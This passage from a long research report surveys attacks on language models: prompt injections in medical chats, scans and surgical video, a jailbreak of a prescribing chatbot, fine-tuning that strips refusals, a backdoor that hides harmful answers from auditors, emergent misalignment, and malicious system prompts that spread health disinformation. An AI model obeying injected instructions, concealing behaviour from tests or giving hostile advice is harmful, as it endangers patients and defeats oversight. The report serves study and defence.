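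The experiment can't show how many patients such attacks would hurt. That depends on four factors:

P(injury) = P(attacker reaches the consultation) × P(unsafe advice | reached) × P(patient follows it | unsafe advice) × P(injury | followed)

The study estimated only how often an injection succeeds once it reaches a consultation. If an attacker reached one consultation in 100,000 and one patient in ten followed the advice, only about one patient in a million would take the wrong treatment, even with a success rate of 94.4%. Nobody has good figures for how often attackers reach consultations, and that rate could rise suddenly if someone compromised a popular app.

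### Instructions hidden in medical images

Hospitals regularly receive scans from outside practices, on a disc or through a server, so an attacker could alter an image before it reaches the hospital's systems. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when an image contains an instruction to call the organ healthy.

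They used images from 18 patients, all with a confirmed and highly visible cancer. The set included liver scans, photographs of skin, endoscopic images and tissue under a microscope. In 594 attacks on four models, the share of cancers that each model missed rose sharply:

| Model | Missed without injection | Missed with injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
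| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Models that miss between 17% and 41% of obvious cancers aren't fit to read scans alone even when nobody attacks them.

The researchers put the instruction in the typed prompt, in the image itself, or in another image sent earlier. Instructions in the prompt or the image itself usually worked, though less well on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and those in an earlier image were less effective overall. On GPT-4o and Reka Core, faint or tiny text that a doctor could easily overlook worked about as well as large, clear text, but faint text was much less effective on the Claude models. Claude 3 Opus missed 69% of cancers when the text was clear and 14% when it was faint. The 14% rate is lower than its miss rate on clean images, which suggests that the faint text had little effect and that percentages from 18 patients are rough.

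Clusmann and colleagues also tried telling the models to behave ethically, having a second copy of the model check the image and the first answer, and doing both. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet benefited. With the ethical instruction, the success rate of attacks on it fell from 64.8% to 27.8%.

### Tests from 2026

Some of the same researchers later moved from still images to surgical video. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 100 clips, with tasks such as spotting bleeding or a surgical sponge. False text that stayed on the screen throughout the clip lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most robust model, from 80% to 50%, and that of OpenAI's o4-mini from 65% to 24%. When the text appeared only briefly at the start or end, Gemini 2.5 Pro still scored above 70%, and its answers sometimes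 included a warning that the text didn't fit the video.

The surgical test also measured false alarms, which the cancer study couldn't do because every image showed a cancer. Without an attack, Qwen 2.5-VL, an open-weight model, correctly judged 70% of the clips that showed no bleeding. When text on the screen falsely reported bleeding, it correctly judged 3% of them.

Another possible safeguard is to have several agents discuss a case, as a panel of specialists would. In *The Model Knows Better*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) tested this on 591 medical exam questions. They added a passage to each patient's record that argued for a wrong answer, and counted how often the system switched to it from the right one. A single Qwen3.8-27B model switched in 28.7% of cases, and two multi-agent systems built on the same model did so in 26.8% and 21.7%. With Llama-3.3-70B, a multi-agent team switched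 more often than the single model, in 60.9% of cases against 52.2%. Every agent reads the same altered record, so none of them can check it against the original.

These rates are well below 94.4%, but they don't show that medical models have become safer, because the exam questions had fixed answers and the attacker was trying to get a wrong option chosen at random. None of these 2026 studies tested the strongest commercial models of late 2026, so they don't show how those models would do in the thalidomide consultation or with the altered scans.

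### Why refusal training can miss dangerous advice

Safety training mostly covers requests that are dangerous no matter who makes them, but medical advice is rarely dangerous for every patient. Methotrexate is a standard drug for rheumatoid arthritis, and doctors still use thalidomide to treat a bone marrow cancer. Recommending either drug becomes dangerous because of a fact about the patient, which may appear several turns or many pages earlier. A classifier that checks only the sentence recommending methotrexate has to either block it or allow it for everyone.

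Claude 3 Haiku's answers fit this explanation. It refused all three times to recommend thalidomide in pregnancy, but followed the injected instructions in all three methotrexate trials. Lee and colleagues suspect that its safeguards include keyword filters. Thalidomide is notorious, so a model could learn to avoid the name without checking whether a drug suits the patient. Three trials per drug are too few to confirm this.

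Lee, Jang and Choi (2026) point out in *MPIB*, a set of medical injection tests, that a harmful answer can have a professional tone and a disclaimer, so a general safety test may pass it. They score each answer from 0 to 4 by how badly it could hurt the patient. Across 13 models, the ratio of moderate to severe harm was higher when the injection was in a retrieved document than when it was in the user's question. Defences that reduced the number of harmful answers didn't always reduce the number of severely harmful ones. The absolute rates of harm are probably too high, because the judge model gave no usable verdict on about 27% of the answers and the main results count those as unsafe.

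For the same reason, Trabilsy, Prabha and colleagues argue in *The PIEE Cycle* (2025) that clinicians should design attacks around realistic patients. In one of their examples, a user pretends to be a senior doctor, since a model may defer to rank as a junior colleague might. They have not yet validated their method.

Models that follow injected advice often have the knowledge to reject it. When Sakib and colleagues asked models to compare injected passages they had followed with the patient's symptoms and test results, the models rejected the passages in 84–89% of cases. In one case, a note citing expert consensus had changed the recommendation for a newborn exposed to HIV from a preventive drug to reassurance alone. The note contained no command for a detector to flag. In one of the multi-agent systems, notes of this kind succeeded in 31% of cases with Qwen and 44% with Llama, even against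 the best existing defence.

The researchers turned this separate check into a defence. A model first sorts the record into findings, such as symptoms and test results, and judgments, such as diagnoses and recommendations. If a judgment supports the system's decision, a model checks all the judgments against the findings alone. The software deletes those that fail, and the system decides again. The defence cut the attack success rate to between 3.7% and 7.4% and changed accuracy on clean records by at most 0.4 percentage points. It might well catch a recommendation of methotrexate if the record mentions the pregnancy. But the check assumes that the findings are true, and a forged test result could pass as a finding.

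### Whether a doctor would notice

Hospitals can have a doctor check the model's advice, but the doctor may not notice if an injection has made the model omit something. *What the model knows but does not say* (Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that some injections made a model leave diagnoses out of its answers. Two physicians judged a sample of answers and flagged almost none of those with an omission, because the remaining text was fluent and reassuring. Doctors, like judges, would have to read the original to notice the omission.

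A conversation can mislead doctors even more. Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026), in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, gave 225 physicians anonymised cases from neurological intensive care, a field they all knew. The researchers instructed the same model to steer each physician towards correct decisions in one condition and towards harmful ones in the other. The share of harmful decisions rose from 2% to 49%, and experience gave no clear protection. Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision with the misleading model, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. Only two physicians suspected systematic manipulation.

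The researchers controlled the model's instructions, but an attacker who adds a line to a referral letter may not gain that much control. The experiment therefore measures how much damage an attacker could do after taking over an assistant, not how easy the takeover would be. It is still strong evidence that a doctor's approval is a poor safeguard when an assistant makes a persuasive case for the wrong treatment.

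### Attacks on assistants in public use

In January 2026 the security company Mindgard attacked the public medical chatbot of Doctronic, an American start-up. Utah had just begun a pilot in which Doctronic's system renews some prescriptions without a doctor's direct approval. MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah’s Rx Refill Bot* (2026) describes how Mindgard got the chatbot to reveal parts of its system prompt and its knowledge cutoff date. The testers then gave it fake announcements dated after the cutoff. According to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026), the chatbot accepted a standard dose of the opioid OxyContin that was triple the real one and reclassified methamphetamine as an unrestricted medicine.

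The testers typed the false news themselves, so this was a jailbreak. But like the invented guidelines in the simulated consultations, it relied on the fact that a model can't tell from the text alone whether an announcement is real.

Doctronic replied that the pilot uses a different system. That system can renew only drugs a patient already takes, from a list of 190 that excludes controlled substances such as OxyContin, and it can't change a dose. A doctor also reviews the first 250 renewals in each category of medication, according to Fortune (2026). If that description is accurate, persuading the chatbot to triple a dose wouldn't change the prescription, because the software around the model doesn't allow it. Mindgard, which sells security testing for AI, had not tested the pilot and said it couldn't prove or disprove that a separate version existed.

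These limits don't protect everything the chatbot writes. Mindgard warned that a manipulated session could also affect medical summaries that a doctor might then rely on. Mindgard says it reported the flaws on 23 January and received an automated message two days later that the issue was resolved. It wrote again on 27 January that the flaws were still there, and Doctronic closed the ticket again. In *How We Jailbroke Heidi Health to Abandon Its Rules*, Mindgard also reports getting past the safeguards of a note-taking assistant for doctors.

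Neither MedCity News nor Axios reports any harm to a patient. Such harm could be hard to recognise, because a wrong dose caused by a prompt injection looks the same in a patient's file as an ordinary mistake by the model. To tell them apart, a hospital would have to keep the exact text the model received.

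## GPT-3.5 Turbo: ten training examples that removed refusals

An attacker who can retrain a model has to attack it only once, because the change stays in its parameters, whereas the attacker in the simulated consultations had to alter each patient's message. In 2023 OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the models behind ChatGPT at the time. Customers uploaded example conversations, and OpenAI trained a private copy of the model on them. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports that ten harmful examples made such a copy answer nearly any dangerous request. The training cost less than $0.20.

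### Harmful, obedient and ordinary examples

The researchers tried three kinds of training data on GPT-3.5 Turbo and on a small version of Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model. The openly harmful data paired dangerous requests with full answers. The identity-changing data consisted of ten handwritten conversations in which the model took on a new, obedient identity and carried out harmless tasks. The ordinary data came from Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions that many developers use.

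To measure the damage, they wrote 330 harmful requests in 11 categories, based on what Meta and OpenAI forbid, and kept them separate from the training data. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of answers with the worst score:

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo before | GPT-3.5 Turbo after | Llama 2 before | Llama 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% | 0.3% | 50.0% |
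| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| 10 identity-changing examples | 0% | 87.3% | 0% | 68.2% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset had its own system prompt. Fine-tuning ran for five epochs on the harmful examples, ten on the identity-changing ones and one on the ordinary ones.

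Training on ordinary data did less damage, but customers who do it have no reason to expect any. The company that supplies the invented hospital's assistant might train it only on correct referral letters and still make it more likely to tell a user how to secretly sedate someone. Refusals weakened most for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened refusals more, so a careful developer can avoid some of the damage.

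*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examines 150 fine-tuned versions of two models. Their safety scores varied, often substantially, with details such as the random seed, a number that determines the random choices made in training. The exact percentages for Alpaca and Dolly may therefore differ in another run. The jump from 1.8% to 88.8% is much too large to attribute to such variation.

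### Why a few updates are enough

Fine-tuning continues the procedure of the main training run on a small set of chosen examples. Each example i has a system prompt sᵢ, a user's message uᵢ and a desired answer aᵢ. If θ stands for the model's existing parameters and Δθ for the change to them, training looks for the change that minimises

L(Δθ) = −Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

The loss L is large when the model assigns low probability to the desired answers. Zou and colleagues minimised the same kind of loss when searching for a jailbreak suffix, but they changed the request and kept the model's parameters fixed.

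Training computes how L would change if each parameter moved slightly, then moves all of them a little in the direction that lowers it. These moves are largest where the model is most wrong. In the earlier toy example, an answer can begin only with "Sorry", which has a score of 8, or "Sure", which has a score of 2. Suppose that every training example begins with "Sure", and that an update can change the two scores directly. With a step size of 1, each update adds 1 − P(Sure) to the score of "Sure" and subtracts the same amount from that of "Sorry". The results are:

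| Updates | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(Sure) | 0.25% | 1.8% | 11% | 43% | 70% | 81% |

Real training changes the scores only indirectly, by changing the parameters, but it can be just as quick. Qi and colleagues attacked Llama 2 with ten examples in a single batch and trained on that batch five times, for a total of five updates.

The change also spreads to other requests, which the toy example doesn't explain. In a 2024 policy brief for Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), the researchers point out that they never trained the model to explain bombs or write malware, yet it did both afterwards. A likely reason is that refusals of different dangerous requests share a mechanism. Arditi and colleagues found that refusals depend largely on a single direction in a model's internal activity. An update that weakens this signal for ten requests would weaken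 it for thousands of others.

GPT-3.5 Turbo already had the knowledge behind these answers before it was fine-tuned on the ten examples. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier paper that describes fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" around abilities that stay in place. Safety training comes late, changes mainly the first few tokens of an answer, and leaves most of the model's knowledge of chemistry and programming intact. To undo it, an attacker has to change how the model begins its answer, which takes much less training than teaching it chemistry.

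Attackers don't have to adjust all of a model's parameters either. A layer may contain a square table W of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, about 16.8 million in all. A low-rank adapter leaves W as it is and adds the product of two thin tables:

W′ = W + B × A

B has 4,096 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 4,096 columns. If r, the rank, is 8, training adjusts only 65,536 numbers, 0.4% as many as in the original table. This lets people fine-tune large models on modest hardware and share the result as a small file. It works both for honest customisation and for removing refusals.

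### What a company can check and a download can't

A customer of a training service controls little besides the examples. At the time of the 2023 experiment, the only other setting OpenAI let customers choose was the number of passes through the data. The company can inspect the examples, add some of its own, test the finished model, check its answers with classifiers and shut it down. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can train it without any of these safeguards.

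Qi and colleagues tried three measures a company could take. The first was screening the training data. OpenAI's training service accepted all 100 openly harmful examples, but GPT-4, used as a judge, gave every one the worst score, so a stricter screen would have caught them. The ten identity-changing examples passed every screen the researchers tried, including GPT-4, because no single example was harmful.

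Adding safety examples, in which the model refuses a dangerous request, helped more. When the researchers mixed 100 of these with the 100 harmful examples, the rate of harmful answers fell from 91.8% to 23.0%. Adding ten to the identity-changing data lowered the rate from 87.3% to 13.0%. Adding 1,000 to Alpaca lowered it only from 31.8% to 22.1%. In every case, the model remained less safe than before fine-tuning.

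A company can also test the finished model, but an attacker can hide the harmful behavior from the test. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo with a backdoor, so that it would refuse dangerous requests unless they ended with a few secret words. Without those words, the model gave the most harmful kind of answer to about 14 of 330 requests (4.2%), compared with about 6 for the original model, a difference an auditor could easily attribute to chance. The rate rose to 63.3% when the requests included the secret words.

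### Jailbreak-tuning

By 2025 OpenAI was screening training data more strictly, as was Amazon, which offered fine-tuning of an Anthropic model. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) got harmful examples past both companies' screens by hiding them among many harmless ones. Google's Vertex AI service had no such screen at the time.

They also tested jailbreak-tuning, in which the harmful training examples include a jailbreak prompt, so the model learns to comply with harmful requests that contain it. The attacker then uses the same prompt on the finished model. On StrongREJECT, a test that scores how specific and convincing a harmful answer is, the best version of this attack came close to the maximum of 1 on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Harmful examples without a jailbreak prompt had raised GPT-4o's score only to about 0.35. Adding a harmless instruction about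 style to those examples and to the later requests raised it to 0.7 or more. The average training job on a closed model cost $50 and took between an hour and a half and four hours.

Jailbreaks that worked better as ordinary prompts also tended to work better in training. A company might therefore find the most dangerous combinations by testing prompts, which is cheaper than training many models. However, Murphy and colleagues based this comparison on few effective prompts. They also found that some newer models were easier to attack. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, was much more susceptible than Gemini 1.5 Flash.

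Murphy and colleagues conclude that a company that releases any model open to fine-tuning also releases its "evil twin", which is equally capable and willing to do anything. Their evidence that the twin is willing is strong, but their evidence that it is equally capable is weaker, because it comes from a general multiple-choice exam and nobody checked whether the answers about weapons were correct. Of the four OpenAI models compared, three kept their exam scores and GPT-4.1 mini lost some accuracy.

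Other attacks avoid openly harmful examples. In *TrojanPraise*, Xie, Song and Luo (2026) removed refusals with data that passed moderation, and their attack succeeded on up to 95.88% of harmful requests. A screen that judges one example at a time can't detect harm that comes only from the whole set. GTG-1002 exploited much the same weakness when it divided an attack into innocent-looking jobs. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) adds that an attacker can combine such data with a backdoor, so that both the examples and the finished model look harmless.

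### What providers allow in 2026

According to its documentation, Microsoft automatically screens the training data for harmful content. If it finds too much, it stops the job, tells the customer which categories it found, and doesn't charge them. If the job finishes, it tests the model for harmful answers before the customer can use it. The service also fine-tunes open-weight models such as Llama 3.3 and gpt-oss-20b, which a customer whose data fails the screening can download and train elsewhere.

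OpenAI also checks the training data and the fine-tuned model, and some customers complain of false alarms. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on the company's forum, a developer says that OpenAI rejected a training file for GPT-4.1 mini, although its own moderation tool had flagged nothing and it had accepted the same data for GPT-3.5. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another developer found that OpenAI rejected a new model although it had approved an earlier one trained on the same dataset. According to a reply, OpenAI had issued an update to prevent this. These individual complaints don't show how often the checks go wrong. But when attackers make harmful data look ordinary, a stricter screen is bound to reject more ordinary data.

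OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. New customers can no longer join, according to its guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*. Existing customers can start training jobs until 6 January 2027, according to a notice quoted in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, and can use their finished models until OpenAI retires the base models. Developers on the forum speculated that OpenAI wanted to save money, or that newer models follow instructions well enough without extra training. The closure will eventually end this route to OpenAI's closed models, but it doesn't affect models that people have already downloaded.

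### Insecure code and harmful answers about other things

Fine-tuning on Qi and colleagues' ordinary data made models more willing to obey dangerous requests. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe a different unintended effect, which they call emergent misalignment, in which a model gives harmful answers to people who asked for nothing harmful. They first reported it in February 2025, and their 2026 article in *Nature* extends that study.

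The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks. In each task, the user asked for code without mentioning security, and the assistant's answer contained a security flaw and no warning. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. The researchers then asked it eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another copy of GPT-4o scored the answers for harm, and the researchers left out incoherent ones.

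The fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers 20% of the time, and the original never did. The fine-tuned model declared that AI should enslave humans and suggested hiring a hitman to a user who was tired of their husband. The rate was about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1. The effect was nearly absent in weaker models.

Three comparisons helped narrow down the cause. Models trained on secure code didn't behave this way, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause it. Models trained on the same insecure code didn't either if the user in the training conversations had asked for it, for example to teach a class. The researchers also trained models to comply with harmful requests, as Qi and colleagues had. These models complied but didn't become hostile to ordinary users, while the insecure-code models usually still refused openly harmful requests.

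The second comparison is the most informative because only the code's apparent purpose changed. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model learns the intent implied by the examples. An assistant that secretly gives its user flawed code looks malicious, so training on such examples may strengthen whatever produces malicious behaviour in general.

The effect doesn't require training on code. In another experiment, researchers told a model to be evil and had it continue sequences of numbers. Its continuations often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The researchers then removed the instruction and trained GPT-4o on the numbers alone. The new model also gave hostile answers, mainly when a question had the same format as the training data. Similarly, asking models trained on code to answer in the form of program code raised the rate of hostile answers and revealed the effect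 in models that had seemed unaffected, so a test with ordinary questions can miss it.

### Competing explanations and replications

Researchers later looked for the cause inside the models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes a study in which researchers fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with nine adapters of rank 1, the smallest possible rank. They found a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to the misalignment. Adding it to the original model made up to half of the answers harmful, and removing it from the fine-tuned model eliminated the misalignment. OpenAI researchers found a similar feature, which they called a "toxic persona". It grew stronger during training on insecure code and then also activated on questions unrelated to code.

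*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes instead that narrow training erodes the model's earlier safety training. That can't be the whole explanation, because Betley and colleagues found the effect in a base model, which had completed only its main training run and had no safety training to lose. This model answered everything with code, so they had to ask their questions inside a programming task, and some answers counted as both insecure code and hostility. The exact rates are therefore doubtful, but the same model gave far fewer hostile answers when trained on secure code. Erosion may still contribute, since the effect is stronger in models trained only to be helpful than in models with safety training.

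Other groups have reproduced the effect by training models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on risky financial advice, reckless advice on extreme sports or bad medical advice. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. Steering the model's internal activations towards honesty lowered the rate to between 20.8% and 24.2%.

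Stopping the training early doesn't reliably prevent the problem, because the model is still getting better at the narrow task when harmful answers begin to increase. Mixing in good examples helps more. In one study, the problem appeared only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure, and a little further training on good examples, even ones from another subject, reduced it substantially.

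Betley and colleagues caution that a model's answers to eight questions may not predict how much harm it would do in practice. Most of the training sets were also at least partly generated by other models, and it is less clear how often natural data has this effect. The result is still a problem for training services, because a screen for threats and hatred would find neither in a file of flawed code.

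### Safeguards that survive retraining

A developer can't supervise a downloaded model, so any lasting protection has to be in the weights. Researchers have tried to train models so that later fine-tuning doesn't restore dangerous abilities. One method, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal activity when it processes dangerous material. It suppresses dangerous answers well at first. But according to O'Brien and colleagues, attackers can consistently undo the existing methods within several hundred training steps. In the team's own test, training on harmless Wikipedia text quickly made circuit breaking ineffective.

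O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute, tried to keep knowledge of biological weapons out of their models from the start. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of text. A simple program first searched every document for terms related to biological weapons. The strictest version removed any document with at least two of these terms, which was between 8% and 9% of the documents. In a milder version, a classifier checked the flagged documents in the last stage of training and restored the harmless ones. This filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model.

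The test used questions about related biology to avoid testing actual weapons knowledge. Some of the questions are easy to guess, since always choosing the longest of the four options gives 46% accuracy, so the researchers removed those that other models could answer from the options alone. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had no options to choose from, and they showed no loss of general knowledge.

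The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with the earlier defences. They had no hidden ability that a few updates could uncover, so an attacker had to teach them the subject.

That makes an attack harder, but not impossible. The 305 million tokens amount to less than 0.06% of the original training data, and the attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. A government or a large criminal group could use far more data and computing power. The models were also small, and the questions tested facts, not the practical skill of making a weapon.

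The filtered models still did well when the researchers included a passage with the answer in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the right passage with a search tool may gain little from the model anyway. They also tried teaching the model false biology and found no convincing benefit over filtering alone.

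Filtering probably works best for specialised facts that appear in few documents. But Kimi K3.1 Pro kept most of its skill at exploiting software flaws even though Moonshot had filtered its training data. Much of what a hacker needs is ordinary programming, which no developer would want to leave out of a coding model.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the most dangerous version they could. Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the published model refused, which reveals little about how dangerous an attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an expert attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

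The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with dangerous requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and its general abilities stayed intact. They then trained it separately on biology, using a web browser and specialist data, and on hacking, using 264 practice challenges.

Biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing. On a set of long questions about biological threats, the published version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version did better than human experts. It was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It scored below o3, OpenAI's closed model at the time, on all but one of the company's biology tests. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit organisation, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's open model R1.

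The extra training barely improved the model's hacking. The model had never refused those tasks, and it mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or stopping too soon. Neither it nor o3 succeeded without hints in simulated networks where they had to chain several steps.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group concluded that even the retrained versions stayed below "High", its threshold for a serious increase in risk. OpenAI was judging its own product, so its choice of tests and threshold matters. Still, checking models against a risk threshold is a much better test than counting refusals, and the researchers published results that show how easily the refusals disappear.

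They also list reasons a real attacker might do better. Their training sets were small, their tools were simple, and they didn't try restoring the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out. But they also didn't retrain the competing open models, which makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it probably was.

### Does open release add to the danger?

Releasing a model's weights lets people run it on their own computers, so the hospital could use one without any patient's record leaving the building. Maor (2026, *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It*) names lower costs, privacy and control as the main reasons organisations adopt such models, but warns that many neglect the risks. Open weights also let outsiders study safety. Arditi and colleagues needed them to find the refusal direction, and O'Brien and colleagues published their own models so that others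 could test the filtering. Openness also keeps a few companies from controlling the technology.

Defenders of open release also argue that releasing another model may add little risk if attackers already have a similar one. Wallace and colleagues made this argument for gpt-oss, judging the added risk to be small because another open model already scored at or near its level on most biology tests.

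Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in that argument. If each new release raises the best score available to attackers by three points, every developer can truthfully say that its model adds little, yet ten releases raise the score by 30 points. The researchers therefore want developers to consider the absolute danger as well as the increase. They expected that even small open models might eventually reach the "High" threshold.

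Critics also point out that a release is permanent, so a developer that discovers a dangerous use a year later can't do what Anthropic did with Fable 5. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall sees the popularity of Chinese open-weight models as a sign that safeguards that depend on the developer are limited. A rule that binds only American companies would leave those models available.

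The worst-case test of gpt-oss is fairly good evidence that releasing the model added little danger in 2025. The same result can't justify releasing a much stronger model. Its developer would have to repeat the test with the refusals removed and with tools as good as an attacker's. A filter against biological knowledge would strengthen the case for release but would do little to prevent hacking.

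## Medical models altered to give false health information

The attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo made the model answer requests that it would otherwise refuse. Someone who wants to spread false health information instead needs a model that seems normal but answers ordinary medical questions wrongly. Researchers have produced this behavior by giving chatbots malicious standing instructions, fine-tuning models on bad advice, editing a small part of a model's weights, and planting false articles in the text used for the main training run.

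### Malicious standing instructions

A company that builds a chatbot on another developer's model writes the system prompt, which its users normally can't see. In *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models*, Modi, Menz and colleagues (2025) used the system prompt to tell five models to answer health questions incorrectly in a formal, scientific tone. They also told the models to invent references and attribute them to real medical journals, according to Cyprus Mail's *It's too easy to make AI chatbots lie about health information* (2025).

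The researchers asked each chatbot ten questions, twice each. The ASCO Post's *Study Finds AI Chatbots Are Vulnerable to Spreading Malicious, False Health Information* lists the questions, which include whether vaccines are safe, how HIV spreads and whether garlic works better than antibiotics. Of the 100 answers, 88 were disinformation. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2-90B Vision and Grok Beta gave false information all 20 times, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 8 times.

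This attack takes no technical skill, and it doesn't change the model's weights, so the same model behaves normally for other customers. Unaltered chatbots aren't fully reliable either. HealthDay's *Chatbots Do Not Perform Well for Misinformation-Prone Health Topics* (2026) describes a February 2025 test of five of them, in which experts rated 49.6% of the answers as problematic and 19.6% as highly problematic. The questions were about subjects that attract false claims, and "problematic" covers more than outright falsehood, so subtracting 49.6% from 88% wouldn't give the effect of the malicious instructions.

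In November 2025 much of the same team tested newer models, this time as ordinary users of public chatbots. Modi, Alex and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*, sent each chatbot 90 requests for false health claims. A third of the requests were direct, a third asked the model to play a character, and a third presented the task as fiction. The table gives the number of requests, out of 30, that produced disinformation:

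| Chatbot and model | Direct | Character | Fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude (Sonnet 4.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini (3.0 Pro) | 0 | 30 | 28 |
| Grok (Grok 4) | 19 | 10 | 25 |
| Copilot (GPT-5) | 14 | 21 | 25 |
| Meta AI (Llama 4) | 14 | 28 | 24 |

Gemini would have looked as safe as ChatGPT in a test with direct requests only. Copilot and ChatGPT both ran on OpenAI models, though different versions, so safeguards around the model may explain part of the gap between them. Copilot had refused every direct request in a similar test in 2023, so an update can also weaken a chatbot's protection. The good results for ChatGPT and Claude don't show how those models would respond to a malicious system prompt.

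*Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* reports that many Chinese hospitals have built DeepSeek into their clinical work, and that DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 produced nearly all the medical disinformation researchers requested.

### Fine-tuning on bad advice

In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) compared standing instructions, which work only while they stay in place, with fine-tuning, whose effects last. They used summaries of 1,200 discharge notes from a hospital's critical care units. For each patient, a model had to prescribe drugs, choose diagnostic tests and say whether to recommend a COVID-19 vaccine.

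In the first attack, hidden instructions told the model to advise against the vaccine, to prescribe ibuprofen with the blood thinner warfarin, a pair that can cause serious bleeding, or to order unnecessary scans. In the second, the researchers fine-tuned the model on the bad answers for 1,000 of the patients but left out the hidden instructions, so that an ordinary question would be enough to get bad advice. They tested both attacks on the remaining 200 or so patients. The table shows how often GPT-4o made each recommendation:

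| Recommendation | Unaltered | Hidden instructions | Fine-tuned on normal answers | Fine-tuned on bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 vaccine | 88.1% | 6.5% | 99.5% | 20.4% |
| Ibuprofen with warfarin | 1.0% | 61.2% | 0.5% | 60.2% |
| Ultrasound | 43.3% | 93.5% | 49.5% | 97.0% |
| CT scan | 64.2% | 90.0% | 75.0% | 92.0% |
| X-ray | 60.2% | 89.6% | 71.5% | 98.0% |
| MRI scan | 29.9% | 93.5% | 45.5% | 97.0% |

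Fine-tuning on normal answers changed some rates too, so it is fairer to compare the last column with the one before it than with the unaltered model.

Hidden instructions and fine-tuning worked about equally well on most models. The exception was PMC-Llama 13B, a medical model that often misread its instructions. It recommended the dangerous pair of drugs for only 11.4% of patients when given hidden instructions, compared with 74.1% after fine-tuning. Newer models were no safer, and Llama-3.3 70B was easier to attack than the older Llama 2 models.

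The altered models also generated reasons for their advice, for example that the vaccine might worsen a patient's existing illness. Yang and colleagues found that the models recommended ibuprofen for patients with kidney disease and MRI scans for unconscious patients with pacemakers.

This attack needed much more data than removing GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, which took only ten examples. The harm grew with the share of bad answers in the training set, and for CT scans and X-rays it levelled off only when that share reached about 75%. One likely reason is that removing refusals mainly changes how an answer begins, whereas here the model had to learn to make a new argument for each patient.

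### Editing a single fact

An attacker can change one fact in a model by editing its weights, without a training set. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, did this to four open-weight models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. They changed 1.1% of the weights, all in one part of one layer.

The method assumes that this part of the layer works somewhat like a lookup table. When the model processes the word "insulin", an earlier step produces a list of numbers, the key k. A table of weights W then turns the key into another list, the value v = W × k, which makes some continuations more likely. The attacker chooses a false value v′ and changes W so that the same key produces it. In simplified form,

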